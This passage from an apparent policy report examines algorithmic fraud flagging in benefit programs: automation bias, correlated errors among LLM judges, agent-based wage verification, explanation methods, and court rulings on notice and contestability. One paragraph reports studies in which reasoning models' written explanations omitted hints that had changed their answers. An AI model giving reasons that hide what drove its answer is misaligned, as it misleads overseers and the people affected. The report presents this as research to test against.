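Studies disagree about automation bias partly because their participants differ. A *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who gain by finishing quickly and have no stake in questions such as whether a defendant will reoffend. The other four all used experts doing tasks from their own field. Where experts doing their usual work did show automation bias, it was much weaker.

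This helps to explain the contrast between online experiments and Allegheny County, but the London police and the American judges were professionals too. The information the reviewer has probably matters as much. A hotline worker has the caller's account, which was not an input to the model, while a police officer comparing two faces uses the same images as the software.

The researchers also asked different questions. Grimon and Mills compared workers who had a score with workers who didn't, while Green mostly asked whether people can tell when a score is wrong. Both findings can be true, because a score may improve the average decision even if the people using it are poor at spotting its errors. The average matters more when an agency is choosing whom to investigate, but an agency about to cut one person's rent assistance needs a reviewer who can spot an error in that person's score.

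### When one model checks another

Staff are expensive, so an agency might use a second model to check the first, or use several and act only when their outputs agree. Most research on this concerns large language models, the kind behind chatbots. In a typical test, researchers have the models grade answers that already have a trusted grade. The tests below don't involve benefit cases, so their error rates wouldn't carry over to a welfare office, but they show how much different models' errors overlap.

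*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had chosen among the three wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

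That 60 percent isn't the r in the formula, because it leaves out how often two models are wrong about the same question. Kohli (2026) measured r directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models were wrong about a third of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39.

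For n equally correlated checkers, a standard formula gives the number of independent checkers that would carry as much information:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Adding more hardly helps, because this number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, here about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time. Kohli used many pairs on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, but ambiguous evidence is also common in benefit cases.

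Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases. The models were right about 92 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The formula for two checks gives nearly the same ratio. At an error rate of 8 percent, it predicts that both checks will be wrong in about 4.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.64 percent if their errors were independent.

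Hossain and colleagues found a partial remedy in adding smaller, weaker models, whose errors had little correlation with those of these leading models (about 0.07). Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the weaker models also made more errors, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less often than the vote of the three leading models on their own (93.3 percent).

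Even a different kind of model may repeat the first model's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two commercial "decision models" at grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that one decision model had made with confidence. Perhaps every model read the criteria too literally, or perhaps the human graders had disagreed among themselves. The data weren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

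A second model can still help find cases that an official should review, because when two models disagree, at least one is wrong. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right, and an agency that treats it as confirmation will miss the errors they share.

### When an AI agent really verifies something

So far, the second model has only reread what the first one read. An AI agent, a model that can also use other software and send messages, could do more. In the rent example, a wage file shows that the tenant earned $3,900 between January and March, far more than she reported. An agent could repeat the subtraction or write to her employer.

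| What the agent does | What it adds | Does it verify the $3,900? |
|---|---|---|
| Rereads her file and explains why the wages look suspicious | Nothing | No |
| Looks up the same entry in the wage file again | Nothing, unless someone has corrected the entry | No |
| Searches a commercial payroll database | Little, if the employer's payroll software supplies both | Not by itself |
| Gets her payslips for the three months | The date and amount of each payment | Yes, if they are genuine and hers |
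| Asks the employer who she is, when she started and what it paid her each week | Her identity, the dates and the amounts | Yes, if the employer looks at its original records |

Only the last two steps could show whether the wages are hers and when she earned them. The Matching Act no longer requires an employee to do the verifying, so an agent's inquiry could probably count as verification. The Labor Department would still require an employee to decide on a fraud finding in unemployment insurance.

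An agent can also draw a bad conclusion from good evidence, for example by misreading a payslip or taking a vague reply from the employer as a yes. The agency should keep the payslip and the employer's exact words so that an official and the tenant can see them as well as the agent's summary. If the employer doesn't answer, the wages remain unverified. It would also be sensible to ask the agent what the tenant earned each week without telling it her risk score of 0.8, since the score could influence how it reads an unclear document.

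Finding the evidence is also easier than applying the program's rules to it. An agent might get the right payslip and then count income that the program excludes. On Vals AI's 2026 leaderboard for questions about SNAP, the federal food-assistance program, Claude Opus 5 came first with 76.93 percent, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90 percent. An agency also cannot rely on staff opinion to judge such a tool. In one randomized trial on real past cases, examiners rated an AI fact-finding assistant highly although it made their work neither better nor faster.

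### SCHUFA and the nominal signature

Many laws treat a decision differently if a person makes it, which gives agencies a reason to add a person who does very little. The EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Green pointed out that, read literally, such rules wouldn't apply if a person had even a nominal role. European regulators had already said that simply approving a system's output doesn't count as human involvement, but they hadn't given a clear test.

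In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the banks made the decisions. According to the National Law Review, the court rejected this argument and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

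The court relied on the German judges' account of what banks did in practice, which was to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was poor (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* describes the court's concern about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, people could not use their rights over automated decisions against the company that calculated it. Those rights include access to meaningful information about the logic involved, which the bank might not have.

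The ruling doesn't ban scores, because the restriction has exceptions, for example where a contract makes the decision necessary. The court left it to a German court to determine whether national law contained a valid exception. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court read the restriction as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if a person doesn't invoke it.

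The case involved two separate organizations, and the court didn't decide what happens when one agency calculates a score and its own staff sign the decisions, but the same reasoning seems to apply. If officials refuse nearly everyone with a high risk score and use no other evidence, the score still determines the outcome. An agency would have a much better argument if its staff cleared most of the people flagged, as British officials probably do with the requests for Universal Credit advances that a model refers to them.

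The court didn't say what share of refusals is too high, and a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show whether officials are checking the hits. If 98 percent of an agency's hits are correct, a careful official should confirm about 98 percent of them. That official could cite evidence other than the score in each case, such as a payslip or an employer's letter. Without such evidence, an official would be drawing on the score as strongly as the banks did.

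### What a working check needs

The reviewer first needs evidence beyond what the computer used. An agency can require this on the review form by asking for the source of each fact and the date it was obtained, and by not accepting the original flag as an answer. If the form asks for the same proof whether the reviewer confirms or rejects the flag, confirming is no longer easier.

Getting such evidence takes time. An official who has to clear 200 flags in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is enough to read a summary but not to get a reply from an employer. Researchers disagree about whether time pressure makes people more likely to follow a computer, and *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that it may depend on the task. But reviewers can't use a payslip that hasn't arrived, however good their judgment, so the quota should allow them to keep cases open while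 they wait for evidence.

Reviewers also need the authority to disagree with the system. Allegheny County's workers could do so with a supervisor's approval, and often did. Michigan's staff mostly lacked that authority because they had to apply the same logic trees as MiDAS.

Finally, the agency has to record how often reviewers reject the computer's advice. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a comparison of six state and county systems, uses this frequency to judge whether human oversight is merely nominal. The frequency is a good starting point, but it means little without an estimate of how many flags are wrong. Suppose a model flags 1,000 people, 860 of whom owe nothing, and officials reject 50 of the flags. Even if every rejection is right, the officials have confirmed 810 false flags. If only 50 of the flags were wrong, the officials may have rejected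 exactly those 50, or they may have rejected 50 correct ones.

It is hard to prove afterwards that a computer swayed a particular reviewer. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to show that automation bias occurred. An agency can more easily measure the bias across many cases. It can ask officials to decide a sample of cases before they see the computer's result, then show them the result and count how often they switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. Researchers already measure automation bias this way, but someone must first investigate the sampled cases fully to establish the correct answers.

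## Explaining and contesting a model's output

Even a careful official can miss facts that only the recipient knows, such as why her name is on a relative's bank account. An agency sends a notice partly to learn such facts, so the notice has to contain something she can answer, and a wage record gives her much more to respond to than a score does.

### Two notices to the same person

Suppose a woman on food assistance reported earning $1,400 in March. The agency could tell her by letter that a bakery reported paying her $4,200 that month, or that her case scored 0.83 and the agency acts on any score above 0.70.

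If the bakery listed a whole quarter's pay under March, she can answer the letter about the bakery with her payslips, because their dates will show the mistake. If she has never worked there, the bakery can check its staff list. In both cases the dispute is about one figure, and the agency has no case if that figure is wrong.

A person cannot refute a score of 0.83 with a payslip. She would have to challenge the inputs, the model, or the conclusion drawn about her from the score.

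| What she challenges | Example | What she would need |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | The agency recorded four people in her household instead of five | The data that the agency gave the model |
| The model | It scores people with irregular wages too high | Test results, or access to the model and an expert |
| The inference | The score is right for people like her, but the agency paid her correctly | Proof of everything that affects her benefit |

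Correcting an input may not change the outcome. If the right household size lowers her score only to 0.78, the agency will still act on it.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) formalizes these challenges. In her case, let y be 1 if the agency overpaid her and 0 if it didn't. Let x be her true characteristics, and p(x) the probability that someone with those characteristics was overpaid. The agency has only p̂, a model's estimate of p, and x̃, the data on file. It acts if p̂(x̃) is above the threshold. With an input error, x̃ differs from x, and with a model error, p̂ differs from p. Even with neither error, p(x) could be 0.83 although she wasn't overpaid (y = 0).

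On this account, the strongest ground for reversing a decision is evidence about y, whether the claimant was overpaid, because the agency's aim is to recover overpayments, not to penalize high scores. But the claimant would have to show that every part of her claim was right, since the agency hasn't alleged a particular error. This reverses the burden of proof, as Robodebt did, although Robodebt's victims at least had an income figure to dispute.

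### How a program produces reasons

The agency could give reasons with the score. Suppose she returned forms late and her wages vary from month to month, and the agency's model uses only these two inputs.

| Late forms | Irregular wages | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.13 |
| Yes | No | 0.33 |
| No | Yes | 0.43 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.83 |

A feature attribution divides the score among the inputs. One common method uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. The program starts from a reference case, here someone who files forms on time, has steady wages and scores 0.13. It then switches the inputs to her real values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each input adds to the score.

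If late forms come first, they add 0.20 (from 0.13 to 0.33). If they come second, they add 0.40 (from 0.43 to 0.83). The average is 0.30. Irregular wages add either 0.30 or 0.50, for an average of 0.40. Together the two values make 0.70, exactly the gap between her score and the reference score. For a model with n inputs, the value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

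The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The term v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have her real values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Amsterdam's Smart Check had 15 inputs, which make 32,768 combinations. Larger models have many more, so programs usually estimate the sum from a sample.

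A counterfactual explanation tells her what change would have removed the flag. She would have scored 0.43 if her forms had been on time and 0.33 if her wages had been steady, both below the threshold of 0.70. Huang and Grote (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that a program usually finds such statements by searching for the most similar case that would get a different result. The method takes little computation, works with any kind of model and produces sentences that most people can understand.

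Both kinds of reason are more useful for giving advice than for settling a dispute. Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which helps someone get a better decision next time, from contesting, which means getting a past decision revoked. The woman can return her forms on time next year, but she still won't know whether the agency overpaid her this year. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a loan applicant learns that her debts were too high for her income. She understands the refusal, but the lender chose what to tell her and treated its decision as final.

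Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find wrong data. If the agency recorded the wrong household size, the program could still report that submitting her forms on time would have removed the flag, giving her no reason to suspect the household entry. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people test a limited number of changes they choose themselves. *Beyond Explanation* proposes a right to do this without seeing the model's internals. She could enter the correct household size and see whether the flag disappears. But she would have to suspect the error before she could test for it, so the agency should show her the data first.

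Sometimes an explanation shows that a model behaves strangely. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine a loan model that raises an applicant's chances when she asks for more money. They show that this behavior is evidence only of errors somewhere among cases similar to hers, so the decision about her could still be right.

### Why the reasons may mislead

Different methods can give different reasons for the same score. Suppose another model gives a score of 0.83 to anyone who has filed a form late, missed an appointment, or both, and 0.13 to everyone else. A man has done both. If a method removes one input at a time, neither appears to matter, because his score stays at 0.83 each time. Shapley values give each input 0.35. A counterfactual method shows that he would have had to change both to get the lower score. All three calculations are correct, because the methods measure different things.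 But an agency that sees the results before choosing a method can choose which reasons to give.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks these explanation methods by how well they meet the Act's requirements. Methods that reflect the model faithfully and give stable answers generally rank near the top. But using a highly ranked method doesn't guarantee that an agency complies with the law, because the scores depend on context and careful configuration.

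The choice of model is a deeper problem because it can change the decision itself. Suppose an agency tests two models on 1,000 closed cases and each gets 900 right. If they share 60 errors, each also gets 40 cases wrong that the other gets right, so their results differ for 80 people. For those 80, the result depends on which of two equally accurate models the agency happened to choose, and even a perfect explanation of the chosen model wouldn't reveal this.

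Equally good models can give conflicting predictions about the same person, which Freiesleben and colleagues call predictive multiplicity. They argue that this is a ground for overturning a decision if the conflicting models have equal empirical and theoretical support. The argument is persuasive when an agency wants to cut a benefit, since the agency has no reason to prefer the model that counts against the person. It is less persuasive when the agency only wants to look at a file, because dropping every case where an equally good model gave a different result might leave few borderline cases to check. Recipients can rarely raise the point alone because they don't have the data to fit a rival model.

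An agency might also ask a large language model to explain its answer in plain English. The explanation will probably read well, but it may not describe what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it.

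The problem seems to be rarer without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Some models gave the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13 percent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. These models are now old, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

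An agency can run the same kind of test on its own system by changing one fact in a case, such as the claimant's nationality, and checking whether the answer changes without the written reasons mentioning that fact. The risk of misleading reasons is greater if the language model receives only the inputs and another model's score, because its explanation of how the score was produced is then a guess.

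### Idaho's care budgets

American courts have mostly dealt with these problems through due process. *K.W. v. Armstrong* concerns an Idaho Medicaid program for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor filled in a form about each person's needs, and software turned the answers into a yearly budget for care outside an institution. Unlike MiDAS and Robodebt, Idaho's software used a learned model, a simple one that state analysts had fitted to past records.

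The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives part of the calculation for one plaintiff, K.C. The tool started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, then made other adjustments. Each amount is a kind of feature attribution, which might make such a model seem easy to contest.

In July 2011 the state changed the tool's variables, weights and starting figure, and many budgets fell. According to midpage's case summary, the notices gave only the new amount. In the original notice, reproduced in *K W et al v. Armstrong et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2012), the state wrote that it calculated the budget from information on the assessment form. Someone whose needs hadn't changed couldn't tell from this whether the assessor had changed an answer or the state had changed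 the formula. The federal appeals court ruled that a Medicaid notice must contain the reasons for the intended action (Willamette Law Online, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2015).

In March 2016, Judge Lynn Winmill rejected a third version of the notice, having already rejected two. In that version, assessors could tick a box to show that they had "observed or verified" a change in someone's abilities. Winmill objected that an assessor could rely entirely on another person's comments, tick the box and explain nothing, leaving the participant with no idea why the state thought he had improved. The judge suggested separate boxes, with a space to explain how the assessor had verified the change.

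The state also had to let people use the assessment booklet in appeals. Until then they could look at it but not copy it or present it at a hearing, because its publisher held the copyright and wanted it kept confidential. Assessors copied scores by hand from many pages onto worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Winmill decided that the risk of error outweighed the publisher's interest, which a court order limiting the booklet's use could protect. A partial settlement, which Winmill preliminarily approved, also let participants and the public inspect and copy the state's budget methods, models and tools.

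This access mattered because the tool was unreliable in ways that even an exact explanation of K.C.'s budget would not have revealed. The analysts started with 3,512 records, but so many were wrong or incomplete that the software could use only 733. A state manager estimated that about 15 percent of participants might need more than the tool gave them. Before the state abolished human reconsideration, reviewers raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered, although people with strong cases were presumably more likely to ask.

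The ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group involved in the case, reports on its *K.W. v. Armstrong* page that the state has not yet introduced a fair replacement. In 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

### Houston's teachers and Arkansas's care hours

Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their students' test scores grew, and could dismiss those who scored badly. The company SAS calculated the ratings with software called EVAAS. A teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017).

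The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes how little anyone could check teachers' scores. SAS kept its formulas and code secret even from the district, which did not audit the scores. Teachers could see which students counted toward their scores, but neither they nor an expert with much better access to the code could reproduce the calculation. Because each score depended on comparisons with other teachers' students, correcting one could change everyone else's. The district cited this and the cost of rerunning the analysis as reasons for not recalculating individual scores.

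Judge Stephen Smith relied on an earlier case about air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court held that the controllers were denied due process because their urine samples no longer existed and couldn't be retested. Smith held that teachers likewise needed a way to test their scores. But Smith would not make SAS reveal its secrets. If an agency makes high-stakes decisions with an algorithm too secret to allow due process, Smith wrote, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

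The ruling let the due process claim go to trial but didn't decide it. Smith rejected the claim that the scores were too flawed to judge teachers rationally, because the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. The district settled in October 2017. AFT, a national teachers' union, said the settlement ended score-based dismissals in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

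The verification Smith demanded was also limited to whether SAS had calculated a score correctly from the right data. A teacher who could reproduce her score would catch a wrong input or a fault in the code. But if a good teacher received a low score from a correct calculation, reproducing it would only produce the same low score.

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set hours of home care for elderly and disabled people, which nurses had previously decided using their own judgment. Recipients argued, among other things, that the state's public notice of the new rule had not made this change clear. The state's supreme court left a temporary order against the system in place in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), and a trial judge ruled for the recipients the next year. In a separate federal case, *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, recipients challenged letters that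 cut their hours without adequately explaining why. Unlike individual letters, which come after the state has chosen a method, public notice lets people object to the whole method before it affects anyone.

### Europe's ruling on explanations

The EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision. It then ruled, in February 2025, on what the company that calculates the score must explain. The second case arose when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good, which gave her good reason to question the refusal.

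According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step, as *Explaining Credit Scores* points out. The court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result. This counterfactual explanation would help her understand the refusal, but not necessarily find a mistake. Knowing which data the company used would probably help her more with that.

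The court also ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains that Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The EU court held that a country may not make such denials a general rule.

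Smith's approach in Houston was to protect the secret and stop the agency from relying on the score. The European approach can get the customer more information, but only if the court or regulator has someone who can understand what the company discloses.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to state the specific, principal reasons when they refuse credit. A lender may not say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The letter about the score of 0.83 would therefore be unlawful if it were a bank's only explanation for refusing a loan.

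The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the rule, says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually considered or scored. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if the connection with repayment isn't clear. But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

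The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons, and these can disagree. Suppose a lender awards points for payment history and time in a job:

| | Payment history | Time in job |
|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 40 | 20 |
| Average for people who barely passed | 50 | 45 |
| Average for all applicants | 75 | 50 |

The applicant's biggest shortfall depends on whom she is compared with. Against people who barely passed, she is short by 25 points on time in her job and 10 on payment history. Against all applicants, she is short by 30 and 35, so payment history becomes the main factor. The CFPB accepts either comparison. This lender could list both factors, but a real model may use dozens, and the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

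The CFPB also issued two circulars on how the duty applies to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covers lenders that base decisions on complex algorithms, and a second circular, from 2023, covers sample forms. According to the CFPB (2023), lenders must give specific reasons even if their model makes these hard to identify, and ticking a reason on a standard checklist isn't enough if that reason is inaccurate.

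The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. They were among 67 documents the agency withdrew that day. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals were not necessarily final.

The CFPB withdrew its guidance, but the duty remains in the law and the regulation. The agency's commentary on scored factors was still online in August 2026. The agency amended Regulation B that year, effective July 21, but Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists changes to the rules on discrimination, on discouraging applicants and on special credit programs, and none to refusal notices. A lender that can't identify the reasons for its model's output is therefore still taking a legal risk.

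Starting January 1, 2027, Colorado will require more. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. The state has since adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026). Access to the data would help people challenge the inputs, because the reasons given for refusing credit are often not enough on their own.

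Credit law is still an imperfect guide for benefits. A lender has to predict whether someone will repay, so the main reasons for its prediction may be the best explanation it can offer. A suspected overpayment is in the past, so a benefits agency can investigate whether it happened.

### Whether disclosure helps fraudsters

An agency may object that explaining how a model works will teach fraudsters to evade it. The objection is reasonable when an input is easy to change. If a model flags forms sent at 3 a.m., a fraudster who finds out can send them at noon. The objection is weaker for wages that an employer reports, since the fraudster would have to change the employer's report.

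Letting people choose which changes to test is riskier. Suppose a model adds up points for 40 yes-or-no inputs, and the agency shows the exact score after each test. Anyone who knows her own score can work out the points for every input in 40 tests, by changing one input at a time. If the agency allowed only five tests per person, eight people could still do this by pooling their results. The agency could reveal less by showing only whether each change removes the flag.

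Showing a person her own data reveals much less, and she needs them to correct a mistake. Courts can also limit who sees sensitive material, as Winmill proposed for the assessment booklet. An agency that cites fraud as a reason to withhold even a person's own data should have to explain what a fraudster could learn from them.

### Deciding on verified facts

An agency can avoid most of these difficulties by using the score only to choose which cases to check. If the bakery's payroll records then confirm the $4,200, the agency can send the woman the letter about her wages and leave out the score. A fraudster who gets such a letter learns almost nothing about the model, and the agency doesn't need to decide which explanation method is right.

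This works only if the score has no effect of its own. If the agency stops her payments while it investigates, it is acting on the score, and she needs a way to contest the score. She may also have a fair complaint about how the agency chose her, for example if the model flags people of her nationality too often. Proof of her wages doesn't answer that complaint, and she can't show the bias from her own file because she would need figures for everyone the model scored.

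Some programs can't make a decision without a formula. Idaho and Arkansas used their tools to calculate how much care to provide, not to flag possible errors for someone to check. An official can verify that a man needs help getting dressed, but no employer or bank has a record of how many dollars a year that need is worth. The agency therefore has to disclose the formula, the data it entered and any changes since the previous year. It also needs someone who can change the result when the formula doesn't fit the case. In Idaho, a hearing officer could send a case back for review but could not change the budget.

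## Agreements, review boards and error monitoring

Verification, notice and appeals correct mistakes one person at a time. Robodebt showed that someone also has to examine each program as a whole. Under the Matching Act, agencies must put the terms of a match in writing, estimate its savings, get a review board's approval and tell the public. Since September 2025, the US government has waived the requirement for a written agreement for many matches that use Do Not Pay, Treasury's payment-checking system.

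### What a matching agreement contains

A source agency must sign a matching agreement with the recipient before handing over records for a matching program. The Privacy Act, as published by the Justice Department, lists eleven things the agreement must specify. In the rent example, the two departments would have to state why they are comparing tenants' records with wages, what law allows it and how much they expect to save. They would list each data field, the approximate number of records and the dates of the match. They would also explain how they will notify tenants about matching, verify hits, protect the data, destroy old records and limit copying and reuse.

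The agreement must include information on the accuracy of the records, but this requirement is weak because it covers only assessments "that have been made", and the Act's list doesn't require anyone to make one. The last item on the list gives the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) access to the recipient's records to check that the recipient is following the agreement.

The agencies send a copy of the agreement to two committees of Congress and wait 30 days before it takes effect. The agreement can last up to 18 months, and the board can renew it for up to one more year. Agencies must also publish a notice in the *Federal Register* at least 30 days before the match begins. This gives advocacy groups a chance to object before anyone loses money, and a late notice can count against the government in court, as it did in the SAVE case.

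### How much the boards restrain

Every federal agency that takes part in a matching program must have a Data Integrity Board, but state agencies don't need one. Ortiz explains that the board's members include the official responsible for the Privacy Act and the agency's inspector general, who may not chair it. The board approves or rejects each agreement, and reviews existing programs every year to decide whether they are still justified. If it rejects an agreement, the agencies can appeal to the director of the Office of Management and Budget.

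The Treasury Department's board looks very permissive. According to the department's *Annual Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Report*, the board approved 62 agreements in 2025, refused none, and granted every extension agencies requested. Nobody alleged or found a violation.

However, 56 of the 62 were renewals. A board may renew an agreement without additional review if the program hasn't changed and each party certifies that it has complied. Only six agreements, two new and four re-established, clearly needed a full review. A board that refused one proposal in four would still approve six in a row about 18 percent of the time, so the lack of refusals proves little. Staff may also have fixed or withdrawn weak proposals before the board saw them.

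One agreement with the Department of Veterans Affairs was allowed to expire in October 2025 because nobody had used it in the nearly three years since its creation. An agreement and its renewal can together last at most 30 months, so the board had apparently approved this one a second time while it was unused. This did not harm benefit recipients, but an annual review should have found that the agreement was not being used.

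The report also leaves out the number of hits and the share that turned out to be wrong, which a recipient would most want to know. Treasury lists each program's purpose and, for some, the ratio of benefits to costs. Without the error figures, a board could approve a very inaccurate match year after year and the public couldn't tell.

### Counting the savings

A board generally can't approve an agreement unless an analysis shows that the match is likely to be cost-effective. The House committee behind the 1988 bill wanted this test because supporters of matching had not yet clearly shown that it saved money.

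The test has large exceptions. A board can waive the analysis under the budget office's guidance. If a statute requires the match, the agencies can skip the analysis for the first agreement. They must do one before renewing the agreement, but it does not have to show a saving. Ortiz describes an agreement on health insurance eligibility in which the agencies conceded that their analysis did not show the match was likely to be cost-effective.

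GAO proposed a method in 1986 that compares the costs of staff and computing with the overpayments an agency avoids or recovers. In a 2014 review, GAO found that most of the agreements it examined did not include an assessment of those elements. The budget office had promised agencies a step-by-step checklist, but GAO found no sign that the office had produced one.

Treasury's benefit-to-cost ratios for 2025 range from 1.98, for a match used to find savings bonds owned by SSI recipients, to 45,583, for one used to adjust Medicare premiums. The entry is "N/A" for every agreement involving Do Not Pay.

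Even a careful analysis can mislead, because a mistaken cut counts as a saving unless someone reverses it. Suppose a match costs $1 million to run and leads an agency to cut $1.98 million in benefits. If half of that amount was cut by mistake and nobody appeals, the government has saved only $990,000, less than it spent, and owes recipients the other $990,000. An agency can't correct for this without checking a sample of its decisions. GAO's method also has no entry for the harm a wrong cut does to the recipient.

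### Cutting off the data and going to court

The Act's strongest sanction is cutting off the supply of data. If a source agency has reason to believe that a recipient is ignoring the duties to verify and notify, or breaking the matching agreement, it must stop disclosing records for the match. It also cannot renew the agreement unless the recipient certifies compliance and the source agency has no reason to doubt the certification.

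The source agency has to act only if it has reason to believe something is wrong, and this part of the Act doesn't require it to check. A state would notice at once if it lost access to the national directory of new hires, but cutting it off would be awkward when federal law requires that state to use the directory.

An individual can sue a federal agency under the Privacy Act, but not a state agency. To win damages for a breach of the matching rules, the person must show that the breach harmed them and that the agency's conduct was "intentional or willful", which requires more than carelessness. They generally have two years to sue. A successful plaintiff gets actual damages of at least $1,000, plus costs and reasonable legal fees.

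The Supreme Court has read these terms narrowly. In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), it held that people must prove some actual damages to claim even the $1,000 minimum. *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) arose from a data match. Investigators had compared pilots' licenses with disability benefit records and found a pilot who had hidden his HIV infection from the aviation authority. He sued over the disclosure of his records, claiming only emotional distress. The Court held that "actual damages" under the Act don't include emotional distress.

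These rulings leave little remedy for someone like the man with the joint account. Suppose Social Security stopped his $900 check for two months because of an unverified hit, then paid him everything it had withheld. If he had to pay a $50 late fee on his rent and could prove that the agency broke the law willfully, he could recover $1,000. If he had instead borrowed from his mother at no cost and only lost sleep, he would recover nothing.

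A group can challenge a whole program more effectively through the general law on agency decisions. The SAVE plaintiffs did so, at least in the district court, without proving that anyone had lost money.

### Do Not Pay and the four-year waiver

President Obama ordered agencies in 2010 to check a "Do Not Pay List" of federal databases before paying anyone. Congress put the system into law in 2012 and kept it in the Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019. Treasury runs the system, and an agency can look up one person, send a file of planned payments, or have Treasury monitor a list of regular payees. The databases include records of deaths, prisoners, people behind on federal debts, and contractors barred from federal work.

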